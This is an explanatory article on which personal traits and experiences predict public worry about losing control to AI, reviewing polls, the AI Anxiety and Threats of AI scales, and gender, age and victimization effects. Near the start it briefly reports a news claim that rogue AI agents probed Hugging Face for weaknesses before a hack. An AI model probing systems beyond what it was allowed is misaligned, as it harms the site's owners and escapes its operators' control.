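# Which personal experiences and traits predict concern about losing control to AI

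## What is concern about losing control to AI, and how is it measured?

Concern about losing control to AI is the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will act in ways that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop. Its extreme form is fear of an "AI takeover", in which AI systems hold lasting power over humanity or destroy it. Computer scientists and philosophers debate the danger itself, while pollsters and psychologists study how many people worry about it, how strongly, and why people who read the same news can differ so much in how worried they are. A predictor is a trait or experience that goes with more or less worry, whether or not it causes the worry. Possible predictors include having been the victim of a crime, use of AI, technical training, religion, politics, personality, sex and age.

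The news in September 2026 included a small case of loss of control. According to a headline that accompanied The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), rogue agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the company OpenAI had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack.

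Misuse is a different danger, in which people deliberately use AI to harm others. For example, a criminal might clone a young woman's voice with AI software and phone her parents to demand a ransom. The software is still under control, because it does what its user wants.

Misuse of AI and loss of control over it can overlap. For example, a terrorist group might release an AI agent with orders to spread and then be unable to recall it. Still, fear of misuse is about people and fear of losing control is about machines, and the same individuals may not hold both. Someone who has lost savings to a fraudster has an obvious reason to fear that fraudsters will use AI, but a much less obvious reason to fear that an AI will escape its operators' control. A survey that combines the two fears cannot show whether people with that experience hold the second.

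### How many Americans were worried in late 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

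Two weeks earlier, Politico had published a poll on much the same subject. The London firm Public First ran it online among 2,064 US adults on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Those figures add up to 63%, which press accounts rounded up to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

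In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were worried and 25% were unworried, compared with 63% and 22% in Politico's. The remaining respondents, who fell into neither camp, made up 2% of Quinnipiac's sample and about 15% of Politico's. If those people had no opinion, then about 74% of everyone with an opinion was worried in each poll.

Both polls came during a burst of alarming news. Landymore mentions a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and the Quinnipiac release refers to warnings about rogue agents. The September figures may therefore be higher than they would have been in a quieter month. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, however, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, much the same as in March. This is some evidence against a large jump, though the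 question was about daily life, not survival.

### What the wording of a question changes

Neither survival question specifies how humanity would die out. A respondent could answer "very concerned" while imagining either a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or machines taking over. The 73% therefore measures worry about the outcome, whatever its cause, and includes people whose worry is about misuse.

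Quinnipiac also asked respondents to choose which concerned them more, and 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% picked autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to hurt others. This goes a little beyond the data, because the question measured which harm concerned people more, but not by how much. Even someone very worried about both had to choose one, so the 33% leaves out people who worry about losing control to AI but worry more about human misuse.

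Since 73% of adults voiced concern about human survival and 33% named autonomous agents as the greater threat, at least 40% of adults, more than half of those concerned, voiced concern about survival without naming autonomous agents. A researcher who looks for predictors of the survival answer is therefore largely studying people whose main worry may be other people.

The share rises again when pollsters ask about loss of control by itself. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll report of September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with the earlier figure of a third, which comes from asking people to rank two fears rather than rate one.

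Asking about likelihood instead of concern changes the answer again. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of late 2025, reported by Android Central, 63% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could not control it, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. So at least a tenth of respondents thought loss of control was likely but did not think the same of the destruction of humanity. A question about survival would not measure these people's fear of losing control. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. The two polls are not good evidence of a fall from 53%, because the first covered Americans in general and the second covered registered voters, and people may take "extinct" to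 be a stricter word than "destroy".

A person can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still be concerned about it, since even a one-in-twenty chance is worth worrying about. How important people consider AI as an issue is a separate measure. Only 6% of Jain's voters put AI among their top two issues, while 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, and about 2% did both. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI to stay under human control, but a person can want that without feeling alarmed.

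Some survey questions don't separate concern about losing control to AI from concern about people misusing it. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 adults commissioned by the campaign group Demand Progress. When asked whether AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous", with the examples of developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users, 63% said yes. Developing weapons with AI sounds like misuse, but either a criminal or the AI system itself could blackmail users, and respondents who said yes could have had any of these in mind.

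Loss of control was more prominent in a study with a looser format. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) invited 330 Americans to record their hopes and fears about AI on an interactive platform. The participants matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. The researchers compared their answers with the published views of 100 people on *Time*'s list of influential figures in AI. Members of the public worried about AI getting out of control, while the influential figures talked more about regulation. Quinnipiac's respondents, by contrast, chose misuse over loss of control as the greater concern by 52% to 33%. The samples, dates and formats all differ, so it is hard to know which result is closer to people's everyday thinking.

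### The AI Anxiety Scale

Psychologists usually prefer a scale to a single question. A scale is a set of statements on one theme. Researchers add up or average a person's answers, so an unusual interpretation of one statement has less effect on the score.

Wang and Wang, two researchers in Taiwan, published the AI Anxiety Scale in 2019 after testing it on 301 respondents. Other researchers have since used it in Chinese, German, Turkish and Indonesian. In this research, AI anxiety is more personal than fear for humanity. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* defines it as fear arising from the challenges of AI-related changes in one's own life.

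The scale has 21 statements in four parts, according to *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students. Eight statements are about learning to use AI, six about AI taking jobs, and three about humanlike robots ("AI configuration"). The other four form a part called "sociotechnical blindness". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 21 to 147. *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* quotes one of the learning statements: "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious".

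The relevant part here is sociotechnical blindness, which *Born to Fear the Machine?* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes as covering fears that AI will malfunction, be misused, cause unforeseen problems, and behave autonomously and escape human oversight. Two of the four statements are about loss of control, one through runaway AI and the other through robot autonomy. A third is about misuse, and the one about unforeseen problems could be about almost anything.

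The term "sociotechnical blindness" comes from a debate in AI ethics. Critics used it for the mistake of forgetting that people design, deploy and run every AI system, and so imagining machines that act alone. They saw fear of runaway AI as a symptom of this mistake. The term later came to be used for a set of statements that measure the fear, but not whether it is mistaken.

It has misled later researchers. A 2026 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, describes this part as covering people's lack of knowledge of AI applications. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, describes it as an inability to understand AI's inner workings, and moves worry about malfunctioning systems into the configuration part. A reader who relied on these descriptions would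 report the results as a finding about ignorance of AI, although the questions asked about machines getting out of control.

A bigger problem is that total scores mostly reflect worry about skills and jobs. Someone who strongly agrees with the two statements on loss of control and strongly disagrees with the other nineteen totals 33 points, close to the minimum of 21. Someone who dreads learning AI and losing work to it, but is calm about everything else, totals 105. Because a predictor of the total score is mostly a predictor of worry about skills and jobs, results on the sociotechnical blindness part alone are worth looking for. Totals are also hard to compare between studies, because some teams use a 16-statement version and others use a five-point answer format with a maximum of 105.

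Studies often report that the scale is highly reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.964 for the whole scale. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of statements, and its maximum is 1. A high value doesn't show what the statements measure.

### The Threats of AI scale

Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) built the scale in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* partly because they were dissatisfied with an older measure, Liang and Lee's fear of autonomous robots and AI. Liang and Lee took four items from a broad survey of American fears: robots that make their own decisions and take their own actions, robots replacing people at work, artificial intelligence in general, and people trusting AI to do work. They found that roughly a quarter of Americans had a heightened level of fear. Kieslich and colleagues object that the four items concern different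 things, and that "robot" and "AI" bring different pictures to mind. Only the first item comes close to measuring concern about loss of control.

They also distinguish threat, the judgement that something could harm you, from fear, the emotion that may follow. For example, someone waiting on a loan decision first works out how likely the system is to reject them. Any fear comes after that, and is unlikely to be of the computer itself.

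Their scale therefore measures how threatening people find an AI system when it performs one of four functions: recognising something, predicting how it will develop, recommending an action, or deciding on the action itself. Each function has three statements, with blanks to fill in for the setting. One medical statement, for example, is about AI applications that "recommend a medical treatment". In autumn 2019 the team randomly assigned 891 members of a German online panel to questions about loans, hiring or medicine. The panel was far from typical of Germany, as 82% had the highest school-leaving certificate. The table gives the average rating for each function, from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening).

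| What the AI system does | Loans | Hiring | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Predicts | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Recommends | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Decides | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Ratings are higher in every column when the system decides than when it only recommends, and the difference is largest in medicine, at about one and a half points. Kieslich and colleagues note that a human still has control when the system only recommends. So people seem to react to the loss of human control itself, even where they are relaxed about the technology. But this loss of control is limited, because the bank or hospital chose to hand over the decision and could presumably take it back. It is neither misuse nor the loss of control that people fear from rogue agents. The scale is therefore good evidence about delegation to machines but rather indirect evidence about fear of a takeover.

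### Reading the statistics

Studies of predictors report their results in a few standard numbers. One is the correlation, written r, which shows how closely two measures move together on a scale from -1 to 1. An r of 0 means that knowing one measure doesn't help predict the other, at least with a straight line. An r of 1 means the two always rise together at a constant rate, and an r of -1 means one always falls at a constant rate as the other rises.

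In *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, respondents rated five statements in which humans plot by means of AI, such as governments and companies using it for constant surveillance, and five in which AI itself is the plotter. Agreement with the two sets was highly correlated (r = 0.78). If concern about misuse and concern about loss of control are as closely related, most predictors of one will also predict the other. This inference calls for caution because some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, which raises such correlations, and because an AI system can escape control without any plot.

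Variance explained, written R², is the share of the differences between people that one or more predictors account for. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.78 means that 61% of the variance is explained. Most links between a personal trait and an attitude are much weaker. For example, a trait that correlates with concern at r = 0.20 accounts for 4% of the differences in concern.

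Four per cent is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a bet. Suppose that you know only that a person is above the median on the trait, meaning in the upper half. How likely is it that the same person is in the upper half on concern? If both measures follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and do so jointly, the answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula comes from writing concern as rT + √(1 − r²)E, where T is the trait and E is an independent remainder, both normally distributed with an average of zero and the same spread. If each person is plotted as a point with T on one axis and E on the other, the cloud of points is round, so the share of people in any wedge from the center depends only on the wedge's angle. People in the upper half on the trait fill a half-plane, an angle of π. Those who are also in the upper half on concern fill a wedge of π/2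 + arcsin(r). Dividing the second angle by the first gives the formula, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.20, arcsin(0.20) is about 0.201, and P comes to 0.564. About 56 of every 100 people in the upper half on the trait are also in the upper half on concern, compared with 44 of every 100 in the lower half on the trait. Chance alone would give 50 in both groups. A 12-point gap across a whole population may matter to a campaigner or a government, but using the trait to guess whether one person is in the upper half on concern is barely better than a coin toss. At r = 0.78, the same formula gives 78%.

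A regression coefficient, written β, is the change in concern that goes with a one-unit change in one predictor while the other predictors stay fixed. Suppose that older people use AI less and worry more. Then AI use will correlate with low concern even if use itself makes no difference. A regression that includes age in effect compares people of the same age, so the coefficient for use would shrink towards zero. Many studies standardise β, which puts it in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A β of -0.20 for AI use would then mean that a person one standard deviation above average in use is 0.20 standard deviations lower in concern than a person with average use, other predictors being equal. An unstandardised β is in points on the original answer format, and half a point is a bigger difference on a four-point question than on a seven-point one.

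Sampling error limits comparisons between groups. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults has a margin of error of ±2.2 percentage points. For a group that makes up a quarter of such a sample, the margin is about ±4.3 points, so a gap of three or four points between two such groups could easily be due to chance.

Nearly all polls of this sort are cross-sectional surveys, which question people once, so they can show that two things go together but not which came first. If people who avoid AI worry more about it, unfamiliarity may feed the worry, or the worry may keep them away. The order is clearer for victimization, since a robbery at twenty comes before a survey answer at forty, but something else, such as growing up in a dangerous neighbourhood, could still explain both the robbery and the worry. The direction is certain for sex and age, because worrying about AI can't change them.

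## How much do sex, age and education explain?

Sex, age and education explain little of why some people worry about losing control to AI and others don't. These predictors have been easy to study because pollsters record them in nearly every survey.

Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, ran one of the broadest tests, described by Travis M. in *Study Report*. In October 2025, 403 people in the United States rated 16 possible concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The list included job losses, scams, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Half the participants also read a longer description of each concern, but this made no measurable difference to their answers.

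People who worried more about one item usually worried more about the others. All the correlations between items were positive, with an average of 0.48. Travis M. ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many answers, and found one dominant factor, which accounted for about half the variance across all 16 items. The natural interpretation is that this factor measures a general level of worry about AI, although some of it may only reflect how people use rating scales.

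Travis M. measured each person's overall concern as their average over the 16 items, then tested twelve possible predictors together: age, sex, education, self-rated knowledge of AI, three measures of conservatism (general, fiscal and social), social class, household income, urban or rural home, religiosity and spirituality. Together they explained 8% of the variance in concern. Only being a woman (coefficient 0.25, p = 0.008) and spirituality (coefficient 0.12, p = 0.003) had statistically significant effects. The p-value is the probability of a coefficient at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero.

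The 8% is probably an overestimate. Twelve columns of random numbers would explain about 3% of the variance in a sample of this size, and the standard correction for this lowers the 8% to about 5%. By comparison, a person's answer on one of the 16 concerns explains roughly 23% of the variance in another (a correlation of 0.48, squared). So someone's worry about AI scams predicts their worry about job losses better than all twelve predictors together predict their overall worry.

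### How big is a coefficient of 0.25?

Travis M. does not say whether the coefficients are standardised, so 0.25 could mean a quarter of a point on the 0–4 scale or something larger. The p-values indicate that the coefficients are not fully standardised. A p of 0.008 means that the coefficient is about 2.65 times its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error), so the standard error is about 0.094. In a fully standardised regression with 400 people, the standard error would be about 1/√400, or 0.05. A coefficient of 0.25 would then be five standard errors from zero, and p would be below one in a million.

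Raw scale points fit much better. If about half the sample were women, the standard error of the gap between the sexes would be about a tenth of the standard deviation of overall concern, so that standard deviation would have to be about 0.94. The published distribution gives nearly the same figure. Half the participants scored above 2.63 and three-quarters above 2, which on a bell curve implies a standard deviation of (2.63 − 2)/0.674, or 0.93.

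Women scored about a quarter of a point higher than men who matched them on the other eleven measures. In a random pairing of one such woman and one such man, the woman would be more concerned about 58% of the time. The spirituality coefficient, also in raw points, is 0.12 for each step on that question.

Age and education may still have a small effect. With 403 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.10, so the survey could easily have missed a weak link.

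### The two items closest to loss of control

The overall score mostly reflects worries other than losing control to AI. The three items that concerned people most were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which are largely about misuse. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth, although the differences in the middle of the ranking are small.

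Travis M. listed every statistically significant correlation stronger than 0.15 for each item. The item on ceding control had none, and the item on superintelligence had one, with spirituality (r = 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30). Being a woman correlated with two other items, autonomous weapons and inequality caused by AI (r = 0.17 for each).

Sex predicted overall concern but had no notable link with either of the items closest to loss of control. This is only weak evidence that women and men differ less in their concern about loss of control than in their concern about AI in general. A correlation of 0.14 would not have been listed, and in a sample of this size it is practically the same as 0.17.

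The items are also imperfect measures of concern about losing control. The ceding-control item is about automated systems gradually taking over decisions, and its longer description gives choosing advertisements and online videos as examples. People could in principle reverse this kind of delegation. The superintelligence item is about an AI that far surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilisation, but its longer description covers both the possibility that nobody could control such a system and the possibility that one person could use it to control the world.

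### How consistent is the gap between women and men?

A larger American survey found a gap of similar size. In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 adults from a commercial panel, matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Participants rated their concern about eight possible outcomes from 1 to 7, including faked election material, scam calls, robots that teach kindergarten children to read, and robots becoming conscious. The average rating was 4.45. Three other measures, also from 1 to 7, covered support for developing AI, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether its effects on areas such as jobs and healthcare will be positive.

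The table gives the regression coefficients in raw scale points. "ns" marks those that are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Predictor | Concern | Support for development | Benefits outweigh risks | Positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | +0.27 | −0.36 | −0.28 | −0.27 |
| Use of an AI writing tool | −0.26 | +0.86 | +0.65 | +0.53 |
| Trust in science | −0.17 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.23 |
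| Belief that scientists should understand all problems before release | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Belief that Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | −0.17 | +0.38 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
| Education | −0.03 (ns) | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Income | +0.04 | −0.03 (ns) | −0.02 (ns) | −0.02 (ns) |
| Religiosity | +0.08 | −0.01 (ns) | +0.01 (ns) | +0.03 (ns) |

Sex was the only demographic trait consistently linked to all four measures. AI use, trust in science and the two beliefs about innovation were linked to them just as consistently. Being white, a Republican or a Democrat made no significant difference to any of the four. The published model has no coefficient for age.

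Palm and colleagues' gap of 0.27 points is on a seven-point scale, while Clearer Thinking's gap of 0.25 is on a five-point scale. Judging by its standard error, the 0.27-point gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a little smaller than Clearer Thinking's. None of Palm and colleagues' eight items is about AI escaping human control. The closest topic is conscious robots, but a robot could be conscious and still be fully under human control.

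Sex also mattered in Castelo and Ward's *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where men saw less risk than women in AI diagnosis, driverless cars and AI in general. No other demographic control made a difference. In an Australian survey, however, men rated many AI-enabled crimes as more likely than women did.

In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Developing it was supported by 39% of men and 25% of women, and the difference remained after controlling for income, education, programming experience and other traits. The survey therefore gave little sign that fear of more powerful AI was mainly a male preoccupation, as some commentators had suggested on the grounds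 that men are less exposed to everyday harms such as biased algorithms. However, fear of losing control is only one of many possible reasons to oppose a technology.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* measured this concern more directly, in a survey of 1,151 adults that included a scale for fear of a "cybernetic revolt". Women averaged 3.10 and men 2.95, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman would be the more fearful about 53 times out of 100. The p-value was 0.04, but the study compared the sexes on nine scales, and that many comparisons would fairly often produce at least one such result by chance. Women may be slightly more afraid of losing control to AI, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they are warier of AI in general.

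### Why might women worry more?

Researchers have offered three main explanations: women dislike risk more, they have more to lose from automation, and they use AI less.

According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, the political scientists Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein and their colleagues surveyed 3,049 Canadians and Americans in November 2023 for a study published in January 2026. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, both below the midpoint of the scale. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes women as "about 11% more likely" to see more risk than benefit, but the 11% is how much higher women's average rating was than men's.

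To measure risk aversion, the team asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Women chose the guaranteed money more often. Among people who chose the gamble, women and men saw about equal risk in AI, and a clear gap appeared only among those who chose the guaranteed money, as one would expect if risk aversion matters. Still, a single choice is a crude measure. IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes* also cites recent evidence that the sexes differ less in risk aversion than economists had thought, and that results depend on how researchers measure it.

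The team also ran an experiment in which participants read about an employer considering generative AI. The stated chance of a net gain in jobs ranged from 100% down to 30%. When the gain was certain, women and men supported adoption about equally. When the chance was 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of five and men's 2.98. Magistro concluded that the gender gap is about "aversion to uncertainty".

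Lowering the chance of a job gain from 100% to 30% makes the outcome worse as well as less certain. A 30% chance is also slightly less uncertain than a 50% chance, because its outcome is easier to guess. Women may therefore have reacted more strongly to the prospect of lost jobs than to uncertainty itself. The experiment still shows that the gap depends on what people expect AI to do, which makes a fixed female dislike of technology less plausible.

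Exposure to job loss is a less convincing explanation on its own. Among people in the study without a university degree, women's jobs were more exposed to automation than men's. But Fortune (2026) reports that women saw AI as riskier than men did whether their jobs were at risk of automation or likely to benefit from AI. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing them at work (2.95 against 2.83). If threatened jobs were the main reason for women's greater worry, women should have been more anxious than men about being replaced.

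*Factors Associated with AI Use in a Norwegian Sample* cites a synthesis of 18 studies that found that men use generative AI more than women in nearly every region and sector. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found that women reported more AI anxiety, less use and less knowledge of AI. Unfamiliarity could be adding to the anxiety. However, Palm and colleagues found their 0.27-point gap between women and men who reported the same use of AI writing tools, so differences in use cannot fully explain it.

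Worry could also come first and keep women from using AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) combined concerns about AI's effects on mental health, climate, privacy and jobs into one index, then used machine learning to test how well the index and other traits predicted personal use of generative AI. Among middle-aged adults, the index was the most important predictor for both sexes. Among older adults, it ranked first for women and second for men. These results don't show whether worry or lower use comes first, and until that is known, lower use is a doubtful explanation of women's worry.

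Risk aversion has the best support of the three, but the tests concern jobs and the general balance of risks and benefits. The closest evidence on loss of control comes from open-ended answers collected by Magistro's team. According to The Brighter Side of News, more women than men mentioned loss of control over the technology, but the same was true of malicious use and misinformation. That looks more like general wariness than a specific fear of losing control.

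### Why findings on age and education conflict

Some studies find that older people worry more about AI, and others find no difference. Findings on education are just as inconsistent. Much of the disagreement comes from treating different questions as if they measured the same attitude. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, for example, the same 2,000 people gave answers that support different conclusions depending on the question.

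| Question | Older respondents | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Do you support developing AI? | Less supportive | More supportive |
| How important is it to manage AI's problems carefully? | Rated it much more important | Rated it slightly more important |
| Do you support developing high-level machine intelligence? | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The same, among people with equal support for AI in general | Over-72s more supportive | Slightly less supportive |

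Before any controls, 57% of college graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with a high school education or less. But graduates were also, if anything, slightly more likely to call AI's problems important. Their greater support for high-level machine intelligence disappeared once the researchers controlled for other traits. Among people equally supportive of AI in general, graduates were slightly less supportive of high-level machine intelligence. This last difference deserves little weight, because it is described as significant in the paper's text but not marked as significant in its table.

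Palm and colleagues found a similar pattern. More educated people were more supportive of AI and more confident that its benefits outweigh its risks, but they weren't significantly less concerned about the eight outcomes. They seem to see more benefit in AI, but not necessarily less danger. This could explain why education predicts answers to questions that weigh risks against benefits. When Magistro's team asked such a question, less educated people saw more risk. Clearer Thinking asked only about concerns and found no link with education.

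Older people were much more likely than younger people to say that managing AI's problems was very important. Zhang and Dafoe asked each person to rate five problems from a list of 13, which ranged from bias in hiring to AI failures that kill a tenth of humanity. 85% of people over 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of people under 38. But older people gave higher ratings to nearly everything on the list, and the average ratings of the 13 problems ranged only from 2.47 to 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 3. Such a uniform gap suggests that older people were more willing to call public problems important in general, so it is poor evidence that they feared any particular one, including loss of control.

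Older people are again more cautious when asked about using AI. *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, a 2026 analysis of European attitudes, found younger people more accepting of every workplace use it covered. Younger people are also more likely to have tried AI. In survey data from 11 European countries, cited in *Factors Associated with AI Use in a Norwegian Sample*, 36% of workers aged 18–34 used AI at work, compared with 18% of those aged 55–74. Controlling for AI use will therefore tend to reduce the estimated effect of age.

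Age also gets mixed up with generation. The youngest group in the 2018 survey was born after 1980, and the oldest of them are now about 45. If a 2026 poll found middle-aged people relaxed about AI, it could be measuring the same generation eight years later rather than contradicting the 2018 results.

### Sorting people into profiles

Studies of age also disagree because a regression on average concern can miss a trait's effect. If a trait makes people less likely to be very calm and also less likely to be very alarmed, the two effects can cancel out and leave the average unchanged.

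Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, looked for such patterns in a Pew Research Center survey of August 2024, with usable answers from 5,255 American adults. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. With four groups and nine questions, the probability of a given set of answers is

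$$P(y_1,\dots,y_9)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{9}P(y_j\mid k)$$

Here π<sub>k</sub> is the share of the population in group k, and P(y<sub>j</sub> | k) is the probability that a member of that group gives answer y<sub>j</sub> to question j. A computer adjusts the shares and probabilities to make the answers people gave as likely as possible. Each person then has a probability of belonging to each group.

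The largest group, "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%), mostly answered "very concerned" to questions about specific risks. The "Extreme Alarm" group (29.1%) mostly answered "extremely concerned", and the "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) mostly answered "somewhat concerned". The smallest group, "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%), gave scattered answers but was the least concerned and the most trusting.

Three of the four groups differ mainly in how concerned they are, as one would expect if a single general level of worry lay behind the answers, as in the Clearer Thinking data. Rafe and colleagues call the groups qualitatively distinct, which therefore seems too strong. They are probably best seen as convenient divisions of a scale of concern. The choice of four was also partly a judgement. The main measure of fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most the team tried, but they stopped at four because the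 gains were shrinking and adding a fifth would have left one group with only 1.5% of the sample.

Even so, the slices show where on the scale a trait makes a difference. People aged 65 and over were less likely than people aged 30–49 to be at either end. Their odds of being AI Ambivalent instead of Concerned Pragmatists were about half as high (an odds ratio of 0.49), and their odds of Extreme Alarm were also lower (0.70).

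A study of average concern would probably report that age makes no difference, even though older people are noticeably more concentrated in the middle groups. In a rough calculation that scores the groups from 1 for AI Ambivalent to 4 for Extreme Alarm, and assumes that people aged 30–49 are divided among them like the whole sample, that age group averages 2.90. Applying the odds ratios for people aged 65 and over raises the share of Concerned Pragmatists from 43% to 51%, and lowers AI Ambivalent from 11% to 6% and Extreme Alarm from 29% to 24%, but the average only rises to 2.94.

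Education did not significantly predict group membership. A model with all the traits, including politics, race, income and region, had a pseudo-R² of 0.025. This isn't directly comparable with the 8% from Clearer Thinking, but both figures indicate that background characteristics predict a person's worry poorly.

Sex was the strongest predictor of being in the least worried group. Men had 1.96 times women's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, but their odds of Extreme Alarm were only slightly lower than women's, and possibly no different (0.90, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.03). The gap between the sexes therefore seems to come more from a minority of unworried men than from a larger number of extremely alarmed women. It is unknown whether the same is true of loss of control, because the nine questions covered only bias, impersonation, privacy, inaccuracy, human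 connection, jobs, general feelings, trust and regulation.

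## Are people who have been victimized more worried?

Surveys that compare crime victims with other people on fear of losing control to AI are hard to find. Researchers who study victims ask about burglary, fraud or hacking, and pollsters who ask about AI rarely record who has been a victim. Any answer therefore has to rely on related research. Victims of crime usually fear crime more than other people do, so one might expect them to worry more about AI as well.

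### Fearing a crime and expecting it

Criminologists distinguish fear of crime, which is an emotion, from perceived risk, which is a judgement of how likely the crime is. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,065 students in Guizhou province for *Fear and perceived risk of cyber fraud victimization among Chinese University students*. Half had worried about cyber fraud in the previous three months, but only 10% thought they were likely to fall victim to it in the next twelve months. Women were more often afraid than men but less often expected to become victims.

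Li, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Fraud against Older People in Hong Kong*, interviewed 1,061 people aged 65 and over, 56% of whom said they had been victims of fraud at some point. Compared with people who reported no fraud, those who reported one to three cases had 1.42 times the odds of being afraid of fraud, and those who reported four or more had 2.15 times the odds. Their odds of thinking themselves at risk were about 1.6 and 2.3 times those of people who reported no fraud.

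Losing money in the latest fraud again doubled the odds of fear (2.12) but made no difference to perceived risk (1.03). Only 22% of the victims had lost money that time, so many had probably seen through the attempt. Perhaps people learn from a failed fraud that fraudsters are about, but learn how bad fraud can be only when they lose money. However, the sample was unusual, because only 4.6% of the people invited agreed to take part and three-quarters of those interviewed were women.

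Research on crime in general mostly finds that victims feel less safe. In *Victimization, perception of insecurity, and changes in daily routines in Mexico*, 55.6% of people who had been victims in the past year called their municipality unsafe, compared with 40.2% of everyone else. But Li and colleagues also cite studies that found no link between victimization and fear. Research on online crime is just as divided. Of the three earlier studies of fear of online crime that Brands and van Wilsem (2019) discuss in *Connected and fearful?*, one found that victims of every type of online crime were more fearful, while the other two found that victimization made no significant difference.

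### Why the type of crime matters

Part of the disagreement may come from lumping different crimes together. Brands and van Wilsem looked at online financial crime alone, using a Dutch survey from February 2016. Respondents rated four statements, including "I am afraid that someone will break into my computer", from 1 to 5, and averaged 2.88. The table shows how much higher victims scored than non-victims of the same sex, age, education, income and device ownership.

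| Experience in the past year | Share of respondents | Difference in fear (points) | Difference in standard deviations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1.5% | +0.57 | 0.66 | 0.6% |
| Computer virus | 3.5% | +0.28 | 0.33 | 0.4% |
| Online fraud | 3.0% | +0.19 | 0.22 | 0.1% |

The last two columns follow from the others and from the spread of the fear scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.86. For an experience that a share p of people have had, and that goes with a difference of b points on a scale with standard deviation s, the variance explained is roughly

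$$R^2 \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,b^2}{s^2}$$

This calculation ignores any overlap with other predictors. For hacking, it gives 0.015 × 0.985 × 0.57² / 0.86², or about 0.6% of the variation in fear across the population. The share is small because so few people had been hacked. Hacking victims were on average two-thirds of a standard deviation more fearful than comparable non-victims, a large difference that is several times the usual gap between women and men in concern about AI. Victimization could therefore strongly affect victims' views of AI but explain little of why some people worry more than others.

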